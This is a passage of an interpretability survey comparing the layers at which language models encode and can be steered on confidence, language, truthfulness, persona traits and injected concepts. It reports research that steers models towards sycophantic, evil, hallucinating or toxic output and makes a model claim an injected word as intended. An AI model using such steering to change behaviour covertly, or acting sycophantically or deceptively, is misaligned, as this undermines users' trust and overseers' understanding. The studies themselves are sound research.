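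One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Zahedi and colleagues also used. In Claude, features for Dallas activate features that represent the concept of Texas, though the model does not write "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital". Both groups feed "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of the word "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features.

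In most of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, features for particular input tokens come first, features for abstract concepts come in the middle, and features that promote particular words come near the output. The late layers also contain features that activate just before a likely word, such as Austin, and lower its logit. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate next-token confidence, much like the suppression neurons that Lad and colleagues counted in late layers, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

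The order is not strict, because Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly and some first-layer features affect the output without acting through later features. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples may be tidier than most.

The order also applies to a single token position. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before that line. The "say rabbit" features appeared only where the word was due. Changing the planned word worked only at the newline, among the tokens tested. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the newline made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The plan is stored at a newline until the model uses it, as Gemma's confidence signal is.

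### The language of the answer

Output language is a good test of the distinction, because one concept has a different word in each language. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Kojima and colleagues and Tang and colleagues proposed a three-stage account in 2024, in which early layers convert text into a language-independent representation, middle layers process it, and late layers translate the result into the target language. Much of the early evidence came from the logit lens, which often showed English-like content in intermediate layers even when the output was in another language.

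Newer studies found similar results using other methods. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared translated sentences' five nearest neighbours in English with those in Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean. In LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse-8B, the neighbours matched best in the middle layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in middle to late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in early to middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found the three stages in the same family of small models, including on open-ended prompts such as "The best dish is".

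Besides comparing activations, Lindsey and colleagues changed them while the model processed prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They suppressed the "antonym" features in the middle layers and activated "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, so the operation is not specific to one language. However, the edit needed about six times the features' normal activation. English also has some advantage, because the shared features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

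Models process the choice of output language separately from the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues switched the output language by replacing features in the first few layers that detect the text's language. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments that switched it by changing a small set of features in the final layers. Both methods can work because, according to the review, the late features read the language's identity from early layers. This information stays in the residual stream until late layers use it to choose words.

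Conversion to the target language in the late layers can also fail. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) decoded intermediate layers during word translation and often found the right concept in a language other than the target. The model may therefore output a wrong word even when its intermediate layers had the right concept. Such failures are unlikely to explain why the last layers worsened calibration outside English in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, because the answers to those questions were letters, which needed no translation.

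### Character traits

A trait such as sycophancy affects a whole response and not just one word. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in the residual stream that strengthen or weaken a trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same procedure:

1. Another language model writes five pairs of instructions, one in each pair to elicit the trait and one to suppress it, plus 40 questions.
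2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. At each layer, the researchers subtract the average activation over the trait-suppressing responses from the average over the trait-eliciting ones.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the final persona vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the layers that Chen and colleagues found most effective. In Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 16 of 32, a relative depth of 0.50. In Qwen2.5-7B it was layer 20 of 28 (0.71), except for the tendency to hallucinate, where it was layer 16 (0.57).

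Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-7B with ten personality traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless". They steered at five layers with the same coefficient, and another model scored the responses from 0 to 100:

| Layer | Relative depth | Average over ten traits | "Careless" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 49.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
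| 15 | 0.54 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten traits, and the other two were already near their maximum without steering. But carelessness alone accounts for nearly half of layer 20's average lead over layer 15, so the peak is less general than the average implies. Only every fifth layer was tested, so the true peak could be a few layers earlier or later. The steering coefficient was also fixed, and a larger one at layer 15 might have worked just as well.

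How researchers compute the vector can matter as much as where they add it. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.1-8B towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating responses and compared methods at equal coherence. At the same single layer, the usual difference-in-averages vector scored 49.8, while a vector trained to imitate the effect of a prompt scored 89.0. Vectors trained together for all layers scored 98.9, so control over a trait isn't confined to one depth. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering every layer worsened results on one personality test and that steering a window of middle layers worked better. Joint training may explain why Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version succeeded.

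Heyman and Vandeputte also checked whether steering produces the same activations as prompting for the trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering one layer towards sycophancy moved that layer's activations further from the prompted ones, but brought later layers' activations closer to them. Steering can therefore work at a layer because later layers can use the change, and the model does not necessarily represent the trait in the same form at that layer when it isn't steered.

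*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered five broad personality traits and found no systematic difference between injection layers. Its result may differ from that of persona-vector steering because it added its vectors only at the last token of the input, whereas persona-vector steering normally continues through the response.

### Truthfulness

Researchers have trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones since at least 2023. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such classifiers fail on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that this failure depends on depth. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, the probes at layers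 4–10 almost always scored false statements above true ones (AUROC close to 0), while probes at the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

A probe on an early layer may be detecting whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" fit in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. By the middle layers, the model seems to have combined this association with the "not". A researcher who chose the earliest layer with high accuracy on simple statements would pick layer 4 and fail to find a representation of truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* chose its detection layer by cross-validated AUROC but prioritized performance on new kinds of data, which guards against this error.

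Steering also works best at middle depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) computed the difference between average activations for true and false statements in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. This direction steered truthfulness at layers 8–20 of LLaMA (relative depths of 0.25 to 0.63 if the model has 32 layers) and layers 8–18 of Qwen. It had little effect in the upper layers and at most layers of Gemma.

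The study set a separate limit on side effects for each layer and measured each effect at that limit. In LLaMA, the limit was about 15 times as high at layer 28 as at layer 4. The upper layers therefore performed poorly despite a higher limit, while the strict limit at layer 4 may have contributed to the weak effect there. The researchers chose the layers for their main comparison in advance, which avo ​ids selecting layers whose results were high by chance.

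At the layers where truthfulness steering worked, steering along the best probe's direction had only 16–70% of the effect of steering along the difference in averages. For sentiment, it had 71–172% of the effect at every layer tested. A truth probe is therefore worse than a sentiment probe at finding the direction that changes the output, even at a layer where both reading and steering succeed.

### Reports of injected concepts

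In concept injection, researchers put a known signal into the model and ask the model about it, whereas for the signals above they have to infer what the model normally represents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, recorded the model's activations for the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. It added the resulting vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

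Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. The researchers tested roughly evenly spaced layers, and success peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model. At later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection. This fits the difference between concepts and words, because a late injection can make the model say "bread" while leaving few layers in which to detect the injection.

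The best layer for injection depended on the task. In a second task, the researchers injected a concept on the tokens of a sentence, and Opus 4.1 had to name the concept and copy out the sentence. The layer at two-thirds depth was again best. In a third task, they put a random word into the model's previous response and asked whether it had meant to say the word. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to claim the word as intended if they had injected the word's concept into the text before that response. This worked best slightly past the halfway point, and injecting at two-thirds depth had no effect.

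The need to pass information to later tokens cannot fully explain the earlier peak, because the copying task also involved injections at earlier tokens. The researchers conclude that the tasks rely on different mechanisms. They took each vector from the layer where they injected it, so a peak reflects both how well that layer represents the concept and how well later layers can respond to it.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injected concepts. They injected the concepts at layer 37 of 62 (relative depth 0.60), which had given the highest success rate. Some features in the next layers respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "No". MLPs at a relative depth of about 0.7 were necessary and sufficient for detection, while naming the concept relied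 on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. An injection at layer 37 can affect only the layers after it, so the depth of the detector depends partly on where the researchers chose to inject.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a task that needs no judgement of free text. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". They then replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with outputs from runs with or without an injection. Groups of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which token it named:

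| Model | Layers searched for gate heads | Layer of router heads | Correct token (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17–23 of 36 (0.47–0.64) | 24 (0.67) | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13–16 of 32 (0.41–0.50) | 17 (0.53) | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21–28 of 48 (0.44–0.58) | 29 (0.60) | 66% |

The researchers looked for gate heads only below the router layer, which partly explains why they found gate heads before router heads. But the activations also separated "none" answers from other answers at an earlier layer than they separated the ten positions from one another. Router heads got the position from the token just after the injected one.

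According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that the representations a model can put into words are in a band of intermediate layers.

### Which signals form in the middle and which come late

Like the meaning of an answer, the truth of a statement and the detection of an injected concept, stated confidence depends on combining several pieces of information. All four take a usable form in or near the middle layers (here, roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the way up), before the model turns them into words.

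The signals that models write in late layers concern particular tokens, such as "Austin" rather than a general idea of the city, a French word rather than an English one, or the first digit of a rating. Next-token confidence is also one of these signals, because the last layers can adjust it without changing what the answer means. Late layers can also remove a signal. When Opus 4 and 4.1 were told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, they represented the concept in intermediate layers, but its representation faded to its baseline level by the last layer.

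Output language fits neither group, since the model identifies it in the first few layers and uses it in the last ones. The evidence is least certain for traits. Steering usually works best at relative depths of 0.5 to 0.7, but training steering vectors for every layer works even better, and one study found no best layer. These trait studies did not trace how steering the middle layers leads to a sycophantic sentence, so they cannot show whether a late circuit converts traits into words, as one does for confidence.

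## How the best layer differs between models and tasks

Researchers who have to pick one layer to read or change need something more specific than a range such as "the middle layers", so they usually test many layers and keep the one with the highest score. This best layer varies widely between models, partly because the models differ and partly because, when several layers score nearly the same, chance determines which one scores highest.

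### Error probes in seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained linear probes to predict hallucinations in seven models. A hallucination here means a wrong answer to one of 500 TriviaQA questions. The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer:

| Model | Layers | Depth of best layer | AUROC before the answer | Questions answered correctly |
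|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9% | 0.619 | 13.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 45% | 0.481 | 9.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0% | 0.631 | 21.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 47% | 0.663 | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 59% | 0.658 | 29.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 25% | 0.603 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85% | 0.630 | 64.1% |

Roy and colleagues' results hardly support their claim that the best layer varies systematically with scale and architecture. The four Pythia models share a design and training data, and their best depths, from smallest to largest, are 45%, 0%, 47% and 25%. Roy and colleagues warn that the 0%, for Pythia-410M, may come from a fault in how they extracted the activations. The scores are also low, and Pythia-160M's is below chance, so its best layer is uninformative. GPT-2 Small answered only about 66 questions correctly, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.04.

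They then tried to correct the errors. At each model's best layer, they took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and added or subtracted it at three strengths in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting. Steering at the final layer also failed.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that steering one layer at one position is too crude. Steering also can't make a model give a fact it never learned. But a fault in the intervention is hard to rule out, because the correction rate stayed at exactly zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, and resampling alone should correct a few errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, random pushes corrected 6–9% of errors on questions that the model had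 answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts.

### Counting layers from the start, from the end or by fraction

Relative depth may not be the best way to carry a result from one model to another. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, also predicted wrong answers, using three Qwen3 models and questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a medical exam. The table gives the median best layer over the three datasets:

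| Model | Layers | Before the answer | From the end | After the answer | From the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 (0.68) | 9 | 19 (0.68) | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 (0.69) | 11 | 25 (0.69) | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 (0.83) | 11 | 57 (0.89) | 7 |

Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that distance from the end describes the best layer more stably than relative depth does. To see how the two rules diverge, suppose the best layer is $d$ layers from the end of a model with $L_0$ layers. For a model with $L$ layers, the rules predict

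$$\text{from the end: } L - d, \qquad \text{by fraction: } L\left(1 - \frac{d}{L_0}\right),$$

and the predictions differ by

$$d\left(\frac{L}{L_0} - 1\right).$$

Starting from the smallest model, where $d = 9$ and $L_0 = 28$, the difference is under 3 layers for the 8B model and almost 12 for the 32B model:

| Model | Predicted by fraction | Predicted from the end | Best layer found |
|---|---|---|---|
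| Qwen3-8B | 24.4 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 55 | 53 before the answer, 57 after |

In the 8B model, fractional depth predicts the best layer slightly better than distance from the end does. All the support for counting from the end comes from the 32B model, where the prediction from fractional depth is off by 10 to 14 layers and the prediction from distance is off by only 2.

That is a large margin, but a median of three datasets is just the best layer for one of them. Both predictions come from the smallest model, where the probe on MedQA had an AUROC of 0.514, close to chance, so one of the three layers behind the median of 19 is probably arbitrary. The datasets also differ more than the models do. After the answer, the best layer's median distance from the end was 15 layers on TriviaQA, 9 on GSM8K and 3 on MedQA, while the models' medians range only from 7 to 11.

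In other comparisons, relative depth is more consistent across models. In the error-detection experiments, restoring the newline worked best at similar relative depths in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B (0.54 and 0.48), but 13 and 32 layers from the end. For detokenization, the plain layer number was most consistent, since Pythia models with 24 and 32 layers both finished at layer 3. Perhaps work tied to the input happens a fixed number of layers from the start, work tied to the output happens a fixed number from the end, and the work in between happens at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. There are too few examples to test this properly.

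Relative depth is also inexact because it depends on the counting convention and on rounding. Layer 23 of a 28-layer model, counting from zero, has a relative depth of 0.82 if we divide by the number of layers and 0.85 if we divide by the highest index. Roy and colleagues' percentages fit the second convention. Rounding matters most in shallow models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared five relative depths, but in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, 0.75 and 0.80 both rounded to layer 12.

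### A best layer that moves without any retraining

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied how a model's descriptions of people differ between names the tokenizer keeps whole and names it splits, a signal unrelated to confidence. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into two pieces. They put matched names of both kinds into the same prompt, such as one about a fellowship applicant that ends "In one adjective, Emily seems". At each layer, they scored each name using the probabilities of adjectives like "excellent" and "lacking", then compared the scores. They chose one layer for each model, mainly by the strength of the difference across four tasks.

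The chosen layers differed between models, and sometimes between a base model and its post-trained version:

| Model | Layers | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 (0.89) | 18 (0.50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 (0.38) | 12 (0.38) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 2 (0.06) | 25 (0.74) |

The chosen layer can change with the test, so post-training may not have moved the signal in Qwen and Gemma. Nayeem and Rafiei also ran the analysis on a panel of eight models, for which they had to change the adjectives and use fewer pairs of names. The chosen layer went from 18 to 30 in Qwen3-4B and from 10 to 25 in Ministral-3B, with no further training of either model. The shift in Qwen was almost as large as the one after post-training.

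Combining tasks makes the best layer even less stable. At layer 2 of base Gemma, nearly all the difference between names came from the fellowship prompt. At layer 25 of the post-trained version, it came entirely from a prompt about a loan. The best layer for a set of tasks can jump because a different task dominates, even if each task's signal stays at the same layers.

### Choosing the part of the layer as well

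Most probe studies use the residual stream after each layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed eight points within each layer, including the outputs of the normalization steps, attention and the MLP. They trained over 144,000 probes. About 54,000 of these were for 24 text classification tasks on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

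In eight of the nine language models, the best place to read was the normalized MLP input. The best depth was about 70% of the way through the model in Qwen3 and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Choosing the best layer but still reading from the residual stream gave only 39% of the improvement from choosing both the layer and the place to read within it. Always reading the normalized MLP input at 60% of depth gave 86% of it.

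Accuracy for three of the models shows how the two choices interact:

| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | MLP input, 60% depth | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

In Llama 3 1B, a probe that reads the residual stream at 60% depth does worse than one on the last layer, but a probe that reads the MLP input at that depth does better. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text, and a few very long vectors can dominate such an average if they aren't normalized. If so, the benefit of reading the MLP input may be smaller for confidence probes, which usually read a single token. In vision models, the best place to probe was most often inside the MLP of the last layer.

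### Flat scores and unstable peaks

Because signals persist in the residual stream, a probe's score often rises through the early layers and then levels off. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured this at ten depths in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes predicted truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown" (none of six attempts at a question would be right). The AUROC for each model and target varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth upward.

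In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 14 of 32 for truthfulness and sentiment but 28 for "unknown". The score for "unknown" was 0.915 at layer 14 and 0.921 at layer 28, with overlapping 95% intervals (0.906–0.923 and 0.913–0.929). A list of best layers would make "unknown" look like a late signal despite this small difference.

An invented example shows how little noise it takes to move a peak. Suppose researchers probe a 32-layer model twice, with a new sample of questions each time, and every measured score has an error bar of ±0.02:

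| Layer | True AUROC | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 12 | 0.800 | **0.809** | 0.795 |
| 16 | **0.805** | 0.803 | 0.801 |
| 20 | 0.804 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| 24 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| 28 | 0.800 | 0.797 | **0.811** |

The highest-scoring layer is 12 in one sample and 28 in the other (relative depths of 0.38 and 0.88), although the model is the same and no score changes by more than 0.014. Layer 16, the true best, does not score highest in either sample.

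Overlapping error bars exaggerate the problem a little, because all layers answer the same questions and a hard sample lowers every score. What matters is the noise in the difference between two layers. If each score has a standard error $\sigma$ and the errors have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.8$, this is 0.0063. A layer truly worse by 0.005 would beat the better one about 21% of the time. With five similar layers to choose from, the truly best layer can easily rank below another. A layer worse by 0.06, like layer 8 in the example, would almost never beat the better one.

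The plateau is much more stable than its peak. In both invented samples, the layers that score within 0.02 of the highest score are 12 to 28, so it would have been better to publish a range than a single layer. It would also help to measure how often each layer scores highest when the questions are resampled.

Steering can be similarly tolerant of the choice of layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by how well they separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. For one method of building the steering vector, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, and trying the top three gave 100%, so several layers were evidently good enough in most cases.

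### The confidence studies side by side

The table below lists the main results on confidence and correctness. A range can mean several effective layers or several separate components, so its width does not measure uncertainty.

| Signal | Study | Model | Layers | Token position | Method | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token confidence | Joshi and colleagues | Four models | 32 each | Where the answer appears | Logit lens | 0.88–0.97 |
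| Next-token confidence, outside English | Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Where the answer appears | Intermediate decoding | From 0.75, worse at the end |
| Stated confidence | Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | Newline after the answer | Steering | 0.34–0.40 |
| Stated confidence | Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | Newline after the answer | Linear probe | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | Final colon | Steering | 0.48–0.56 |
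| Stated confidence | Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | During generation | Steering | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | Miao and Ungar | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | During generation | Steering | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | Miao and Ungar | Mistral-7B | 32 | During generation | Steering | 0.84 |
| Stated confidence | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Last prompt token | Ablation | 0.72–0.97 |
| Stated confidence | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Last prompt token | Ablation | 0.46–0.96 |
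| Stated confidence | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Whole prompt | Edge attribution | 0.64–0.96 |
| Verdict on an answer | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Newline after the answer | Patching | 0.54 |
| Correctness signal | Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Last prompt token | Linear probe | 0.75 |
| Correctness signal | Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Last prompt token | Linear probe | 0.85 |
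| Correctness signal | Roy and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Last prompt token | Linear probe | 0.25 |
| Correctness signal | Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Before or after the answer | Linear probe | 0.69 |
| Correctness signal | Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 64 | Before the answer | Linear probe | 0.83 |
| Correctness signal | Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 64 | After the answer | Linear probe | 0.89 |

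The entries for Qwen2.5-7B alone range from 0.54 to 0.96, and those for Gemma 3 27B from 0.34 to 0.65. Comparing rows for different models therefore reveals little about those models unless the signal, position and method match. Miao and Ungar's three steering results match in all three respects, and their values are close together. The two correctness probes in Qwen2.5-7B nearly match, but one study used maths problems and the base model, while the other used trivia and the chat version.

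### Likely causes, and what the comparisons can isolate

The effect of the task is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can hold the model and method fixed. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* did this with Qwen2.5-14B. On a test of errors in summaries, the features that predicted errors were concentrated at particular depths. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the predictive features were weaker and spread over the whole network, with the strongest at a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.6.

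Tasks do not seem to follow the same order of depth in every model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best steering layer for four behaviours. For refusal it was layer 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral, and for toxicity it was 10, 20 and 21. Steering can work poorly even at the best layer. In Qwen, steering refusal at layer 20 had the opposite of the intended effect 71% of the time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its truth probe separately for each of 12 models and three datasets, rather than assuming a common depth.

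The effect of scale is harder to isolate because larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones. The shift in Qwen3-32B could come from depth, width or differences in training. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison and show no trend, but their probes were too weak to reveal a subtle one. In Odonnat and colleagues' language models, which range from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the best layer stayed between 50% and 70% of the model's depth.

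The evidence on instruction tuning is limited. Roy and colleagues suggest that tuning explains the late peak in Qwen2.5-7B, which is 60 percentage points deeper than the peak in Pythia-6.9B. But they note that the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and they did not compare tuned and untuned versions of one model. Nayeem and Rafiei did, but their results were unstable, as described above. Directions that Miao and Ungar took from base models also shifted the ratings of the chat versions, so tuning cannot have completely reorganized how those models produce stated confidence.

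The best evidence that model families differ is the gap Odonnat and colleagues found between Qwen3 and the other two families, because they tested several sizes of each family on the same tasks with the same method. But families can differ in both architecture and training recipe, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The tasks also didn't involve confidence.

Two models with the same design and training data might also have different best layers by chance, because they started from different random weights. None of these comparisons included such a pair, so it is unknown how large a gap chance alone could produce.

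## Why different methods point to different depths

The best layer can differ between methods even when the model, the signal and the token position stay the same. At the newline after the answer in Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the confidence rating most at layers 21–25. But when Kumaran and colleagues probed the same token, activations from near layer 40 added the most to what token probabilities already predicted. A probe on layer $l$ detects what the layers up to $l$ have written, while steering at layer $l$ works only if later layers still read what it changes.

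### A signal that outlasts its use

By layer 40, attention has already moved most of the information used for the rating from the newline to later tokens, so steering the newline there is too late to change the rating much. A probe still works at that layer because no earlier layer has erased the signal. It may even work better than at layer 25, because the layers in between can re-encode the same information along directions that are easier to decode with a linear probe.

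A low probe score is also poor evidence that a layer is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the count, although probes recovered little information about it there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from object tokens, but patching them had no effect.

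The best layers for probing and steering sometimes coincide. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, probes did best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5–7. In the other, steering shifted the output by up to 91 percentage points at layers 8–10 and by 39 at layers 5–7, and the researchers found no mismatch with the probes. Training can evidently affect whether a mismatch appears.

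### Probing and steering in the same models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, from November 2026, has the most systematic comparison. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly at a relative depth of about 0.44. Its data are true and false answers from TruthfulQA, 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews and, for the concept "unknown", 4,000 PopQA questions.

Instead of comparing one probe with one steering vector, they built a range of directions between the two:

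$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as true and false answers, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary for other reasons, so it makes a good probe. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ turns towards $\Delta\mu$, the usual steering vector.

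Suppose the groups differ by 2 units along direction A and 1 unit along direction B, with variances within each group of 16 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the weights are 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/1 = 1, so the probe depends mostly on B. If the activations are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.67 for $\Delta\mu$. But adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the activations only 0.55 units along $\Delta\mu$. If the model's behaviour responds mainly to movement along $\Delta\mu$, the probe's direction will steer the model less effectively than $\Delta\mu$, even though it separates the groups better.

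To compare steering directions fairly, the researchers measured each one's effect at the strength that changed predictions on 200 neutral sentences by a fixed amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for $\Delta\mu$. The best steering directions were much closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probes were. Across ten depths, they were at least as close in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

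The split was smaller for "unknown", the concept closest to confidence. Steering towards it made models abstain more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The probe's direction raised abstention on these questions by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, about as much as $\Delta\mu$ did (30 and 18). In Llama, the probe's direction had a weaker effect than $\Delta\mu$, raising abstention by 32 points compared with 44. The researchers steered towards "unknown" at only one depth, so these results do not show which depth works best.

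For the other two concepts, they measured both probing and steering at every depth. In Llama, the results at five of the ten layers were:

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness, best probe's AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, best probe's AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
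| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, the AUROC for truthfulness fell by only 0.009, while the steering effect fell by 98%. Sentiment steering did not fade in the late layers, possibly because its outcome was measured differently. The sentiment score is the odds that the next word is positive, such as "great", and a late layer can raise those odds directly. The truthfulness score compares the probabilities of whole answers, which depend on more than a few favoured words.

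Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering vectors. The researchers fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to carry directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. A transferred $\Delta\mu$ kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own $\Delta\mu$, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap arises because AUROC flattens near 1. On the d′ scale, which does not flatten, probes transferred better in 9 of 12 comparisons. Finding the same readable signal in a second model is therefore only modest evidence that the same intervention will work there.

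A similar problem arises when researchers use probes to choose which components to steer. *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the attention heads that best separated right from wrong answers to maths problems improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it. Steering heads chosen instead by their estimated effect on the first answer token raised accuracy in three open models.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

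*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that activation patching was almost no help in choosing where to intervene on factual knowledge, even though patching itself changes the computation.

They used causal tracing, a corrupt-and-restore method like the one Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the tokens for Paris and restored the outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then used a method called ROME to edit the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If the best layer to edit is the one where the fact appears, edits should work best at the layers where restoring the outputs has the largest effect.

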